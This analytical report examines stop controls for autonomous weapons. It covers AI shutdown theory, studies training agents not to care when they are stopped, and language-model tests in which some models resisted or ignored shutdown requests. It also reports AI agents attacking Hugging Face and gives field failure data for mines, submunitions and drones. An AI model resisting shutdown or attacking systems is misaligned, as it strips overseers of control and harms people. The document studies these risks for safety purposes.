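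Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a press is 30 per cent if the system leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 60 per cent if it tries to cause one. If the system rates continuing at 10 and being shut down at 0, the expected values of the three choices are 7, 9 and 4, so it will try to prevent the press. If it rated shutdown above continuing, it would try to cause the press.

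The first theorem proves that every system that meets six conditions behaves this way:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, apart from what the tampering leads to.
- It is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes that it rates equally.
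- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a better chance of getting the outcome it prefers.

A system could escape the first theorem by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows why this is difficult for a useful system. Thornley imagines a system that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. It may run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts either way, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run with a long one. If it can rank any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. It prefers one run to the other in the remaining 30 or more, so it often has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

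The third theorem concerns what the system will give up to prevent a shutdown. A useful system has to be patient enough to accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient systems will give up more. The result again assumes that the system can rank every pair of outcomes. A weapon might give up fuel or time.

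Training a system to dislike tampering would mean the third condition in the list no longer holds, but Thornley doubts that this would be enough. Engineers can train against the kinds of tampering they think of, but they can't tell whether the system has learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden acts. The aversion may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward that never came up in training.

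Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorems ignore the effect of asking the system to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. People also seldom demand a shutdown without a reason, so a request gives the system information. A system that cares about human preferences may prefer complying with a request to resisting it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such a system would not meet the third condition.

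Thorstad is examining whether the theorems support fears of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, and part of his reply is that a system can fall short of perfect obedience without being anywhere near that dangerous. This is less reassuring for weapons, because a weapon that ignores one stop order can kill a family in a car. Carey's objection also applies to his point about information, since a system with an error in its goal may draw the wrong conclusion from the request. But he is right that the theorems do not show that any particular system meets all their conditions.

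### Training a system not to care how long it runs

Thornley's remedy is to drop the assumption that a system can rank every pair of outcomes. The system should prefer some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. In practice, it picks a length at random and then does the best it can within that length. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such a system would behave in the wider world as though it could not affect its chance of being shut down, and so would not use resources trying to change it.

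Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained systems this way in small grids, where they moved from square to square and collected coins. Each grid also had a button that delayed shutdown. The system played the same grid many times without being able to see or remember how long its earlier runs had lasted. Its reward for a coin was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

In this formula, *c* is the coin's value and *m* is the most the system could have collected in a run of that length. *i* is the run's number in the series, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *a* is the number of times the system has already chosen this length. The constant λ was 0.9 in the grid experiments. If the first four runs were all long, a fifth long run multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or 1.23. Since the system cannot keep count, its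 best strategy is to choose at random.

In new grids, the trained systems collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose, against 64 to 67 per cent for systems with an ordinary reward. The trained systems scored about 0.75 to 0.77, and the ordinary systems 0, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two. Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* had reported similar success with simpler agents.

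Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model on text versions of the grids. In 1,000 new examples, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen. In a separate test of 100 examples, the model could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer. It did so 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training.

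An online post with the same title, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test in which two language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model, a large improvement for such an unusual training method. But American test ranges allow a termination system to fail at most once in a thousand commands, so software that interfered with its stop control a quarter of the time could not replace such a system.

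The remedy also reduces performance. In one of the grids, the system can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary system would always press the delay button and collect 4, while a perfectly trained one would collect 3 on average. Both would receive the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and points out that it has no upper limit. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary system would average 100 and the trained one 51.

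Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in the wider world, where the system would treat the chance of a shutdown as fixed, but they have yet to test this. The remedy also depends on the training carrying over to situations much more complex than a grid of 25 squares.

### Tests on language models

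In shutdown tests, language models have usually stopped when told to, but some have carried on, at rates that vary widely with the model and the task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models doing software work and did not involve a physical robot.

Their results on authentication bear most directly on stop controls. They compared models that could check a signature on the stop request with models that received only plain text. Models with the signature check failed to stop less often in 12 of 14 comparisons, although the two sets of tests also differed in some other ways. Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey false ones planted in their data. One stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, while another stopped for none but often ignored genuine ones. Designers face the same conflict between missed stops and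 false stops with radio receivers.

Some models verified that a shutdown request was genuine and continued anyway, so a signature check does not guarantee a stop if the model controls what happens after the check.

Thorstad warns against reading too much into such tests. In the experiment he examines most closely, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions to allow shutdown. Other researchers found that clarifying the instructions further eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. Clear wording is an easy precaution, but an armed drone also needs a stop control that works even when its software misunderstands its instructions.

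### What investigators learned from the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack is evidence about observation. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation in August. Investigators used stored records to reconstruct the conduct of about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 had joined the attack. However, OpenAI had not identified its agents from these records in time to stop the attack. Even a complete log cannot help stop an incident if nobody connects its contents with what is happening outside.

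A loitering munition may finish its flight in half an hour, so its operator must be able to tell from the telemetry within seconds that something is wrong.

### How far the evidence carries over to weapons

None of these studies tested a weapon, so the failure rates of language models cannot be used to estimate how often a weapon's AI would interfere with its own stop control. In the shutdown tests, the request reached the model as text, and the outcome depended on how the model responded. A separate termination receiver on a weapon does not depend on the weapon's software in this way. The tests are more relevant to a weapon whose stop orders pass through its mission planner, which is a good reason not to route them that way.

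A manufacturer could run the real mission software in simulation, connected to the real stop control, and compare how it behaves when a stop is likely and when a stop is impossible. Any differences in route, radio use or reported status would need an explanation. Even 300 runs without interference would not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, interference in almost one run in 100. Biyani and colleagues also warn that models may recognise a test and behave differently. A simulated battlefield may be easy to tell from a real one.

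Engineers can check whether the mission computer can interfere with the stop control more reliably than they can predict what its software will do. If the computer can't interfere, the remaining risk from the software is mainly in what it does before anyone orders a stop, including where it flies and what it reports.

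## Field counts and accident investigations

Most field data on built-in expiry come from self-destructing mines and submunitions (bomblets that a cluster shell or bomb releases in the air), because armies have used them in very large numbers. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and British artillery fired more than 100,000 self-destructing submunitions into southern Iraq in 2003. These weapons have no software that could pursue a goal, so when one fails to destroy itself, the cause is a fault, the conditions or human error.

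Unwanted stops are easier to count than missed ones for most stop controls, but harder for self-destructing mines. A mine that self-destructs too early leaves only a crater, while one that fails to self-destruct lies where it fell until someone finds it.

### Two ways for a mine to expire

The CCW already has rules on how mines expire. Its *Amended Protocol II* defines a mine as "remotely delivered" if it is delivered by artillery, missile, rocket or mortar, or dropped from an aircraft. Mines launched from less than 500 metres away on land generally do not count. According to UNODA's summary of the rules, *CCW Amended Protocol II*, mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery or missile must have both a self-destruct and a self-deactivation mechanism. Under the UN's December draft on autonomous weapons, either mechanism alone would be enough.

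GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a review of American mine use in the Gulf War, includes the US Army's description of its scatterable mines. A mine needs two signals at launch to arm. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. Once the mine has had time to come to rest, it tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and blows up at once. The rest stay live until somebody sets them off or they self-destruct. The self-destruct time can be set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and mines blow up when 80 to 100 per cent of that time has passed, so four-hour mines start blowing up after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

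If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the mine still becomes unable to fire once its battery dies, because the fuze needs electric current. The Pentagon expects the battery to be dead within 90 to 120 days. The battery runs down without a command or working software, even if the mine's clock has frozen. If it dies early, the mine can no longer destroy itself or attack.

The same method could work in a loitering munition with a small battery that powers only the fuze. The battery would have to drain continuously, with no way for the main software to slow the drain or for anything on board to recharge it. Even then, self-deactivation is slow and leaves the explosive in place.

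### The count in Kuwait

The Pentagon told GAO that the self-destruct mechanism works 99.99 per cent of the time, which means one mine in 10,000 would fail to blow up, and that the battery backup works more than 99.999 per cent of the time. The evidence came from a proving ground, where testers had used almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and found none live afterwards. At 95 per cent confidence, that result puts the rate of live mines at no more than about one in 22,000, but only under proving-ground conditions. The Army's own field manual gave a much higher failure rate, with 2 to 5 per cent of mines failing to self-destruct as intended, or 200 to 500 in 10,000.

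After the war, Kuwait paid an American bomb-disposal company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines there that had failed to self-destruct. If the Pentagon's figure for the failure rate were right, about 12 of all the mines that American forces used in the war would have failed this way.

The Department of Defense replied that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. CMS had reported 746 RAAMs, which are artillery-delivered anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. Nobody has resolved this discrepancy, and it casts doubt on the company's labels.

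But the errors would have to be enormous for the 99.99 per cent figure to be right. Even without any of the artillery mines, CMS reported 1,046 air-dropped Gators out of 116,770 used. That is a failure rate of 0.9 per cent, about 90 times the official one, and it leaves out the other six sectors and Iraq. If the official rate was right, about 99 in every 100 of those Gators must have been something else. Poor records of how many mines were dropped can't explain the number either. At one failure in 10,000, it would take more than 10 million mines to leave 1,046 duds, and American forces took only about 2.2 million mines of all types to the region.

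There are also good reasons to trust the company's work. About 150 of its staff were retired military bomb-disposal experts, and Kuwait paid for cleared land, not for each item found. The Pentagon's own mine programme manager visited the operation and thought its methods and records were thorough and accurate. The Pentagon gave GAO no alternative figures.

The count is evidence only about the self-destruct mechanism. A mine that failed to self-destruct may still have gone dead when its battery ran out, so the 1,977 duds do not contradict the claim about batteries. However, some CMS staff thought they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected that the desert heat had set them off. If they were right, a mine can remain dangerous long after its battery should have died.

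Some of the disagreement may come from what each side counts as a failure. In one test of the Volcano mine system after the war, 66 of 564 mines failed, or 11.7 per cent. Only one of them was a dud that could still explode. Six had gone off early, one had gone off late, and 24 had never armed, though a soldier who has to cross the field can't tell an unarmed mine from a live one. Depending on the definition, an official could honestly report a failure rate of 12 per cent or 0.2 per cent from the same test.

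Other American tests also produced failure rates far above one in 10,000. In July 2000 the Army put the dud rate for RAAMs at more than 7 per cent with a short timer and more than 10 per cent with a long one. All American self-destructing mines since 1970 have used the same basic expiry design, so GAO thought other types might fail in similar ways. The ground can also cause failures. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines land on their edges, and a RAAM that has not settled within 30 seconds will not arm.

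Bomb-disposal teams plan for these failures. Their procedure for Gators is to wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest self-destruct setting, and then normally to blow up any remaining mines from a distance.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli submunition, had a reputation in the 2000s as the most reliable of its kind. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the target. Each bomblet arms as it spins through the air, and the impact should set off its detonator. Arming also lights a slow-burning charge, which should fire the same detonator about 15 seconds later if the impact did not. The M85 has no battery, so it cannot self-deactivate as the mines do.

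King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. At three sites, a clearance team searched the surface and the soil beneath. The researchers then used the empty casings and other parts to work out how many shells had landed there, leaving out shells that had failed to open properly.

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
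|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | 196 at most | 19 at least | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At the Norwegian rate, the 392 bomblets in Lebanon would have left four or five duds, but the researchers counted 42. Civilians would have encountered more, because the shells excluded from the count also left duds. At site 601 Alpha, three of these shells left 43 duds among their 147 bomblets.

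The sample has a bias, which King and colleagues acknowledge. Clearance teams hear of a site because someone has found duds there, so the sites where every bomblet exploded are missing. This probably inflates the rate, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. If each bomblet had a 1.11 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 58,000 times. (Bomblets from one shell share the same spin, so their failures are not fully independent, and a bad shell is somewhat likelier than that.)

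Two other sites provide a rough check. At one, the researchers found at least 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a 1 per cent failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit that square, and there was no sign of such a bombardment. At the other, the clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit, but expected a full search to find more duds. The true average for Lebanon may therefore be below 10 per cent, but it was very probably well above 1 per cent.

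### Why the tests were too optimistic

The Norwegian tests hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, which is ideal for the impact fuze, so the fuze alone set off 9,278 of the 9,408. The self-destruct mechanism had only 35 real trials and worked in 26 of them, a success rate of 74 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 88 per cent.

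Of the 104 duds in the Norwegian tests, 95 had never armed. The self-destruct charge does not light until the bomblet arms, so it could not destroy those 95. Without any self-destruct mechanism, the tests would have left 130 duds instead of 104. The headline figure of 1.11 per cent is therefore mostly the result of a good impact fuze and good ground.

In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the backup had failed. The two share a detonator, and a bad one disables both. Two receivers with the same programming mistake have the same weakness, but in Lebanon clearance teams could collect the duds and examine them. A self-destruct charge for a loitering munition would need its own detonator, and its timer should start at launch, even if the warhead never arms.

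The sites were mostly stony, so soft ground, a common cause of poor results, does not explain these. The weather was also good, and the Israeli crews were professionals under little return fire. King and colleagues point to damage as the bomblets leave the shell, collisions in the air and excessive spin. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, and in Norway the largest charge raised the failure rate to 1.47 per cent. Israel has guns that can fire an even larger charge. The proposed causes are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed, so the gap between 1 and 10 per cent remains only partly explained.

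### What the manufacturers and armies replied

Several governments and manufacturers stood by test results showing failure rates below 1 or 2 per cent. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent. After a 2005 trial in Norway produced a rate of 2.3 per cent, the British defence ministry combined that result with acceptance tests and calculated a rate of 1.9 per cent. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked near Basra remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent, but nobody there kept systematic records.

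Some critics argued that no one could calculate a failure rate for Lebanon without Israel's records of where it fired and how much, which Israel has not released. The objection is fair for the country as a whole, but at a single site a careful search for shell parts can replace the records. Switzerland responded that it had modified its own version of the M85, but King and colleagues doubted that small changes would help with most of the causes they had found.

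Others quoted a much lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which leaves out duds that supposedly cannot explode. But in tests, rough handling could arm unarmed bomblets and then set them off. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden.

The argument has resumed since Lithuania withdrew from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Supporters of such withdrawals say that newer self-destruct mechanisms have reduced the danger. In a notice for the September 2025 re-release of Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), the organisation's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, disagrees, saying that no submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. Norwegian People's Aid clears these weapons and supports the ban, and a study of one submunition in one war cannot prove so broad a claim. But a government that believes its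 new mechanism is better could publish a field count, which the test figures above cannot replace.

Cluster munitions are a worse problem than most autonomous weapons would be because each one carries many submunitions. Johansen gives the example of 500 missiles with a 10 per cent failure rate. If each carries one warhead, they leave 50 duds, but if each carries 950 submunitions, they leave 47,500. Launching 500 loitering munitions would be like the single-warhead case. Fifty live warheads would still seriously endanger local residents, and a lower expected number is not evidence that the self-destruct mechanism works.

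### Aircraft that flew on

Unlike mines and submunitions, an aircraft can leave its intended area if it fails to follow its lost-link routine. None of the aircraft in the following cases chose its own targets, so the accidents are evidence about links, routines and operators, not about targeting software.

On 13 September 2009, American operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the aircraft was on a course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote area. The Reaper hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

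Leaked Pentagon documents revealed more details almost a year later. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), citing a *New York Times* report on the documents, describes repeated attempts to regain control of the Reaper before an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram as a last resort. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan. It had also failed to follow its safety routine for lost contact, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010).

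Operators could not send a stop command because they had lost control of the Reaper, and its onboard routine apparently did not act. The fighter succeeded because it did not depend on the Reaper's radio, computer or control station. Using a fighter was possible only because the United States controlled the sky and had one within reach. The Air Force announced the loss the same day, before investigators could have studied any recorded data, and gave few details, so the public record does not show why the safeguards failed.

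The best-documented runaway is a Fire Scout, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter, which flew towards Washington on 2 August 2010. Operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should have returned to base, but it flew more than 30 kilometres the other way and entered restricted airspace around the capital (FlightGlobal, 2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was out of contact for about 20 minutes and reached a point about 40 miles from Washington.

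The operators recovered the helicopter by switching to a second ground control station, which restored the link. This is good evidence for keeping a backup station, since the lost-link routine had failed and the helicopter was working normally. It also helped that the helicopter's transponder signalled lost communications to air traffic controllers and that the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA throughout. Even so, controllers came close to having it shot down, according to the trade site UAS Vision.

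A Navy admiral attributed the failure to a "software logic flaw". The Register, citing *Aviation Week*, adds that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the helicopter then dropped the routine and flew on. If so, a test that only switched off the transmitter would have missed the fault. To find it, engineers would have had to let single commands through at many different moments while the link was failing, as a weak or jammed link does.

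The Navy identified the fault within about three weeks, wrote a correction and restricted flights in the meantime. It had an intact aircraft to examine, while investigators of other lost-link accidents have had much less evidence.

Three losses of the MQ-1 Predator, an older and smaller aircraft than the Reaper, illustrate this. In April 2009, one carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact over the war zone. It crashed without returning to base, and searchers recovered the wreckage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The following month, another lost its return link, which carries data back from the aircraft. It also failed to return to base, and nobody found a crash site, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009).

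The third disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. The Air Force concluded that the cause was a lost link, which operators could not restore "for unknown reasons", according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019). The aircraft's location was still unknown more than a year later.

The lost-link routine may not have failed in all three cases. An electrical fault could disable the radio and bring the aircraft down within the same minute, leaving no routine able to fly it home. The routine might also have started correctly before bad weather or enemy fire brought the aircraft down. The Air Force's finding for 2017 describes the last thing the operators saw. Investigators can establish little more without the aircraft or a copy of its log.

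### Stops that nobody wanted

The Fire Scout also came close to the opposite error. In a June 2011 report, the Pentagon's director of operational testing described how an operator's headset cord had pressed the space bar and started the helicopter's self-destruct procedure. Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self-Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter* reports that the procedure takes several steps and that the aircraft survived.

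The stop control worked as designed, but the protection against starting it by accident failed. The extra steps worked, much as the separate arm and terminate commands do on a test range, but they would also slow down an operator who meant to end the flight. A guarded switch would prevent the accident without adding a step. Encryption would not have helped, because the command came from the right keyboard at the right station.

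Inexperience may have made such slips more likely. According to UAS Vision, the same director, Michael Gilmore, found that operators had arrived for a pre-deployment rehearsal with classroom and simulator training but only two real flights. Experienced operators had to train them further.

His report also records that Fire Scouts on the frigate *Halyburton* had completed only 29 of 58 missions, and the dispute over this count matters for dead-man controls. According to Breaking Defense (2011), the Navy's programme executive, Rear Admiral Bill Shannon, accepted many of the criticisms but did not think a five-minute loss of the data link should make a five-hour mission incomplete. He also said the Navy had corrected the problems early in the voyage and the aircraft had performed much better afterwards. The testing office wanted the programme to fix the deficiencies before fielding the helicopter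 widely, according to DOT&E's *Vertical Take-Off and Landing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (VTUAV) (Fire Scout)*.

Shannon's argument is reasonable for a surveillance flight, because five minutes is less than 2 per cent of five hours. For an armed aircraft with a dead-man control, the same gap is 300 missed heartbeats at one per second. A timer set to four minutes or less would have expired and sent the aircraft home. The flight would count as a success under the Navy's preferred method, but the same gap would have caused a false stop in a weapon with a strict dead-man control. A completion rate is therefore little help in choosing a timeout, because it leaves out how long each loss of contact lasted.

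Unwanted stops can also go unrecognized as stops. If a drone turns back because its link dropped, the crew may log a communications fault or an aborted mission, and a mine that explodes two days early usually isn't logged at all. In the Volcano test, which was observed, early explosions outnumbered late ones by six to one.

### Why published accidents give no failure rate

The published cases include more missed stops than false ones, but this doesn't show that missed stops are more common. A runaway helicopter near Washington is more likely to make the news than one that lands early on its own base. Both runaway aircraft became widely known partly by chance. CBS credits *The New York Times* with first reporting the Fire Scout's flight, more than three weeks after it happened, and the fuller account of the Reaper depended on a leak. Armies also have less reason to investigate the loss of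 a cheap loitering munition than the loss of a Predator, which the Air Force valued at about $3.9 million.

Occasionally there is enough information to try to estimate an incident rate. The Fire Scout fleet had flown about 1,000 hours when one of the helicopters strayed towards Washington, and a Navy spokesman said that nothing similar had happened before. For one event in 1,000 hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one event in 40,000 hours to one in 180. Even that range overstates the method's reliability, because nobody would have made the calculation for a fleet without a runaway.

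Failures of a lost-link routine should also be counted per lost link rather than per flight hour, because the routine runs only when the link fails. Three runaways would be alarming after 30 lost links but an excellent result after 300,000. The Register describes lost links as commonplace for uncrewed aircraft, which usually circle until contact returns, but almost all of these uneventful cases stay in squadron records.

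## Combat use under jamming, capture and supplier control

No one has shown that an enemy caused the link failures in those accidents. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals near the front heavily enough to defeat many radio-controlled drones before they can strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Designers on both sides have responded by making drones less dependent on the link, which usually leaves the operator less able to stop an attack.

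### From radio control to no link

First-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching the camera picture, depend heavily on radio. The Hungarian article *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, published by Qubit, puts the hit rate of Ukrainian FPV pilots at 40 to 60 per cent in favourable conditions in 2023, and below 20 to 30 per cent in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. A fall from 50 to 25 per cent doubles the average number of drones needed per hit from two to four. Some pilots lost the picture a few hundred metres from the target, and the drone flew on blind until it crashed or its battery ran out.

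The comparison exaggerates the change over time because it sets good conditions in one year against bad ones in the next. Qubit also cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming, which it attributes to the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Both sets of figures are now mainly of historical interest because drones have changed a great deal.

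In spring 2024 Russia began using drones that unwind a glass fibre behind them for up to 20 kilometres. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, so the pilot still receives video and can call off the attack until the last moment. But a fibre can cost $500, sometimes more than the drone, and its weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. The fibre also leads back to the pilot, and Qubit reports that Ukrainian units have followed fibres to Russian drone bases and destroyed the bases with rockets.

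Another way to counter jamming is to have software guide the drone during the last seconds of an attack. Russia first used machine vision this way in the Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The cheap Molniya drone now has a similar function, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the American think tank CSIS. After the operator locks onto a target, the software tracks a moving, high-contrast shape in the camera image without identifying the object, and continues the attack if the link fails.

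A drone that continues its attack after losing contact does the opposite of what a dead-man control requires, because the operator can no longer stop it. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock onto a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming cuts contact at the start of that run, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

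| Design | Effect of jamming the control link | Can the operator stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control | The pilot loses the picture and the drone usually misses | Yes, while the link works |
| Fibre-optic control | None | Yes, unless the fibre breaks |
| Software for the last seconds | The drone continues to the chosen target | Only until the link fails |
| No link | None | Not after launch |

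The last design has no radio. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a recovered Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Such a drone is immune to jamming and escapes the detectors that soldiers and civilians use to pick up control signals, as Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* explains. Removing the radio therefore prevents the operator from intervening and deprives people on the ground of a warning.

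### The V2U loses its modem

Beskrestnov had previously seen this design only on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. The V2U's first known combat use was in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate concluded the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. It could probably also navigate under jamming by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground.

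The early V2U had a mobile-broadband link that used a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. A pilot could fly the drone manually over this link, and so could have steered it away from a target. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had the modem, but those recovered in October and November had no means of outside communication.

The missing modem is direct evidence that nobody could recall those later drones. CSIS also concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, but it infers this from the onboard computer, the recovered software and the drones' behaviour in the air.

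One of the incidents behind that conclusion is weaker evidence than it first appears. In May 2025, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and attacked after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. CSIS treats the attack as an example of autonomous target selection. Long War Journal more cautiously suggests that the software may have confused civilian and military targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a pilot may have been watching or even steering the drones.

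### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, heading for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None was transmitting. One hit the wall of an apartment building near the station and exploded close to people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old accounting student and two men aged 41 and 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation of the strike, published on 24 August. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside Molniya drones. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Specialists could therefore read the stored terrain images, which helped the drone stay on course, and the code, which showed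 what kinds of target its developers had trained it to attack.

The code is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the missing antennas, because a drone without an antenna might be following a preset route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. But the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials and specialists for what the code contained. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this only holds if the findings are confirmed.

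Accounts also differ on how much of the targeting people did. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, they directed it to a specific petrol station, and its software chose a target on the final stretch, probably the propane tanks. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert, writes in Salon that people selected the station and the software picked only the aim point, which she considers a more limited form of autonomy than the V2U's.

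Under the US directive, the drone resembles a semi-autonomous weapon if the station was the target, but it is an autonomous one if the operators chose only a place to search and a class of object. The published details fit either description, because "the propane tanks at this station" is both a specific target and a class of object in a small area.

However the target was chosen, the immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to fly around a building. A stop receiver alone would probably not have saved anyone, because the drone sent no images that would have let an operator see the wall ahead.

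### What recovered drones can and cannot show

The Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If the drones carried a self-destruct mechanism, it did not work, and nothing had erased their computers' memory. This helped the investigators, who might have learned very little from encrypted modules. The accounts mention terrain images and code but no history log, so they do not establish what was in the fatal drone's camera view or which object its software had selected.

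A drone can store camera frames without a link, and investigators can read them later if the memory survives and they have the key. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no one can verify afterwards what a drone saw or targeted on a jammed mission. The claim does hold in practice when the only copy of the frames is beside the warhead.

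Wreckage is also a biased sample because a drone that hits its target leaves little to examine. Intact finds therefore overrepresent drones that missed, crashed or carried faulty fuzes. CSIS cites a report of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, and examining a few recovered aircraft cannot show what share of the drones launched fly without a link. Designs also vary, and Mediafax identifies the computer in one recovered Molniya as a FlyCore board, not an Nvidia module.

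A safeguard that worked would be especially hard to spot. If a drone reached its time limit and came down in an empty field, the people who found it would probably assume it had broken down. To calculate how often such limits work, analysts would need the number of launches, the limits programmed into each drone and where each one came down. The force that launched the drones holds most of that information.

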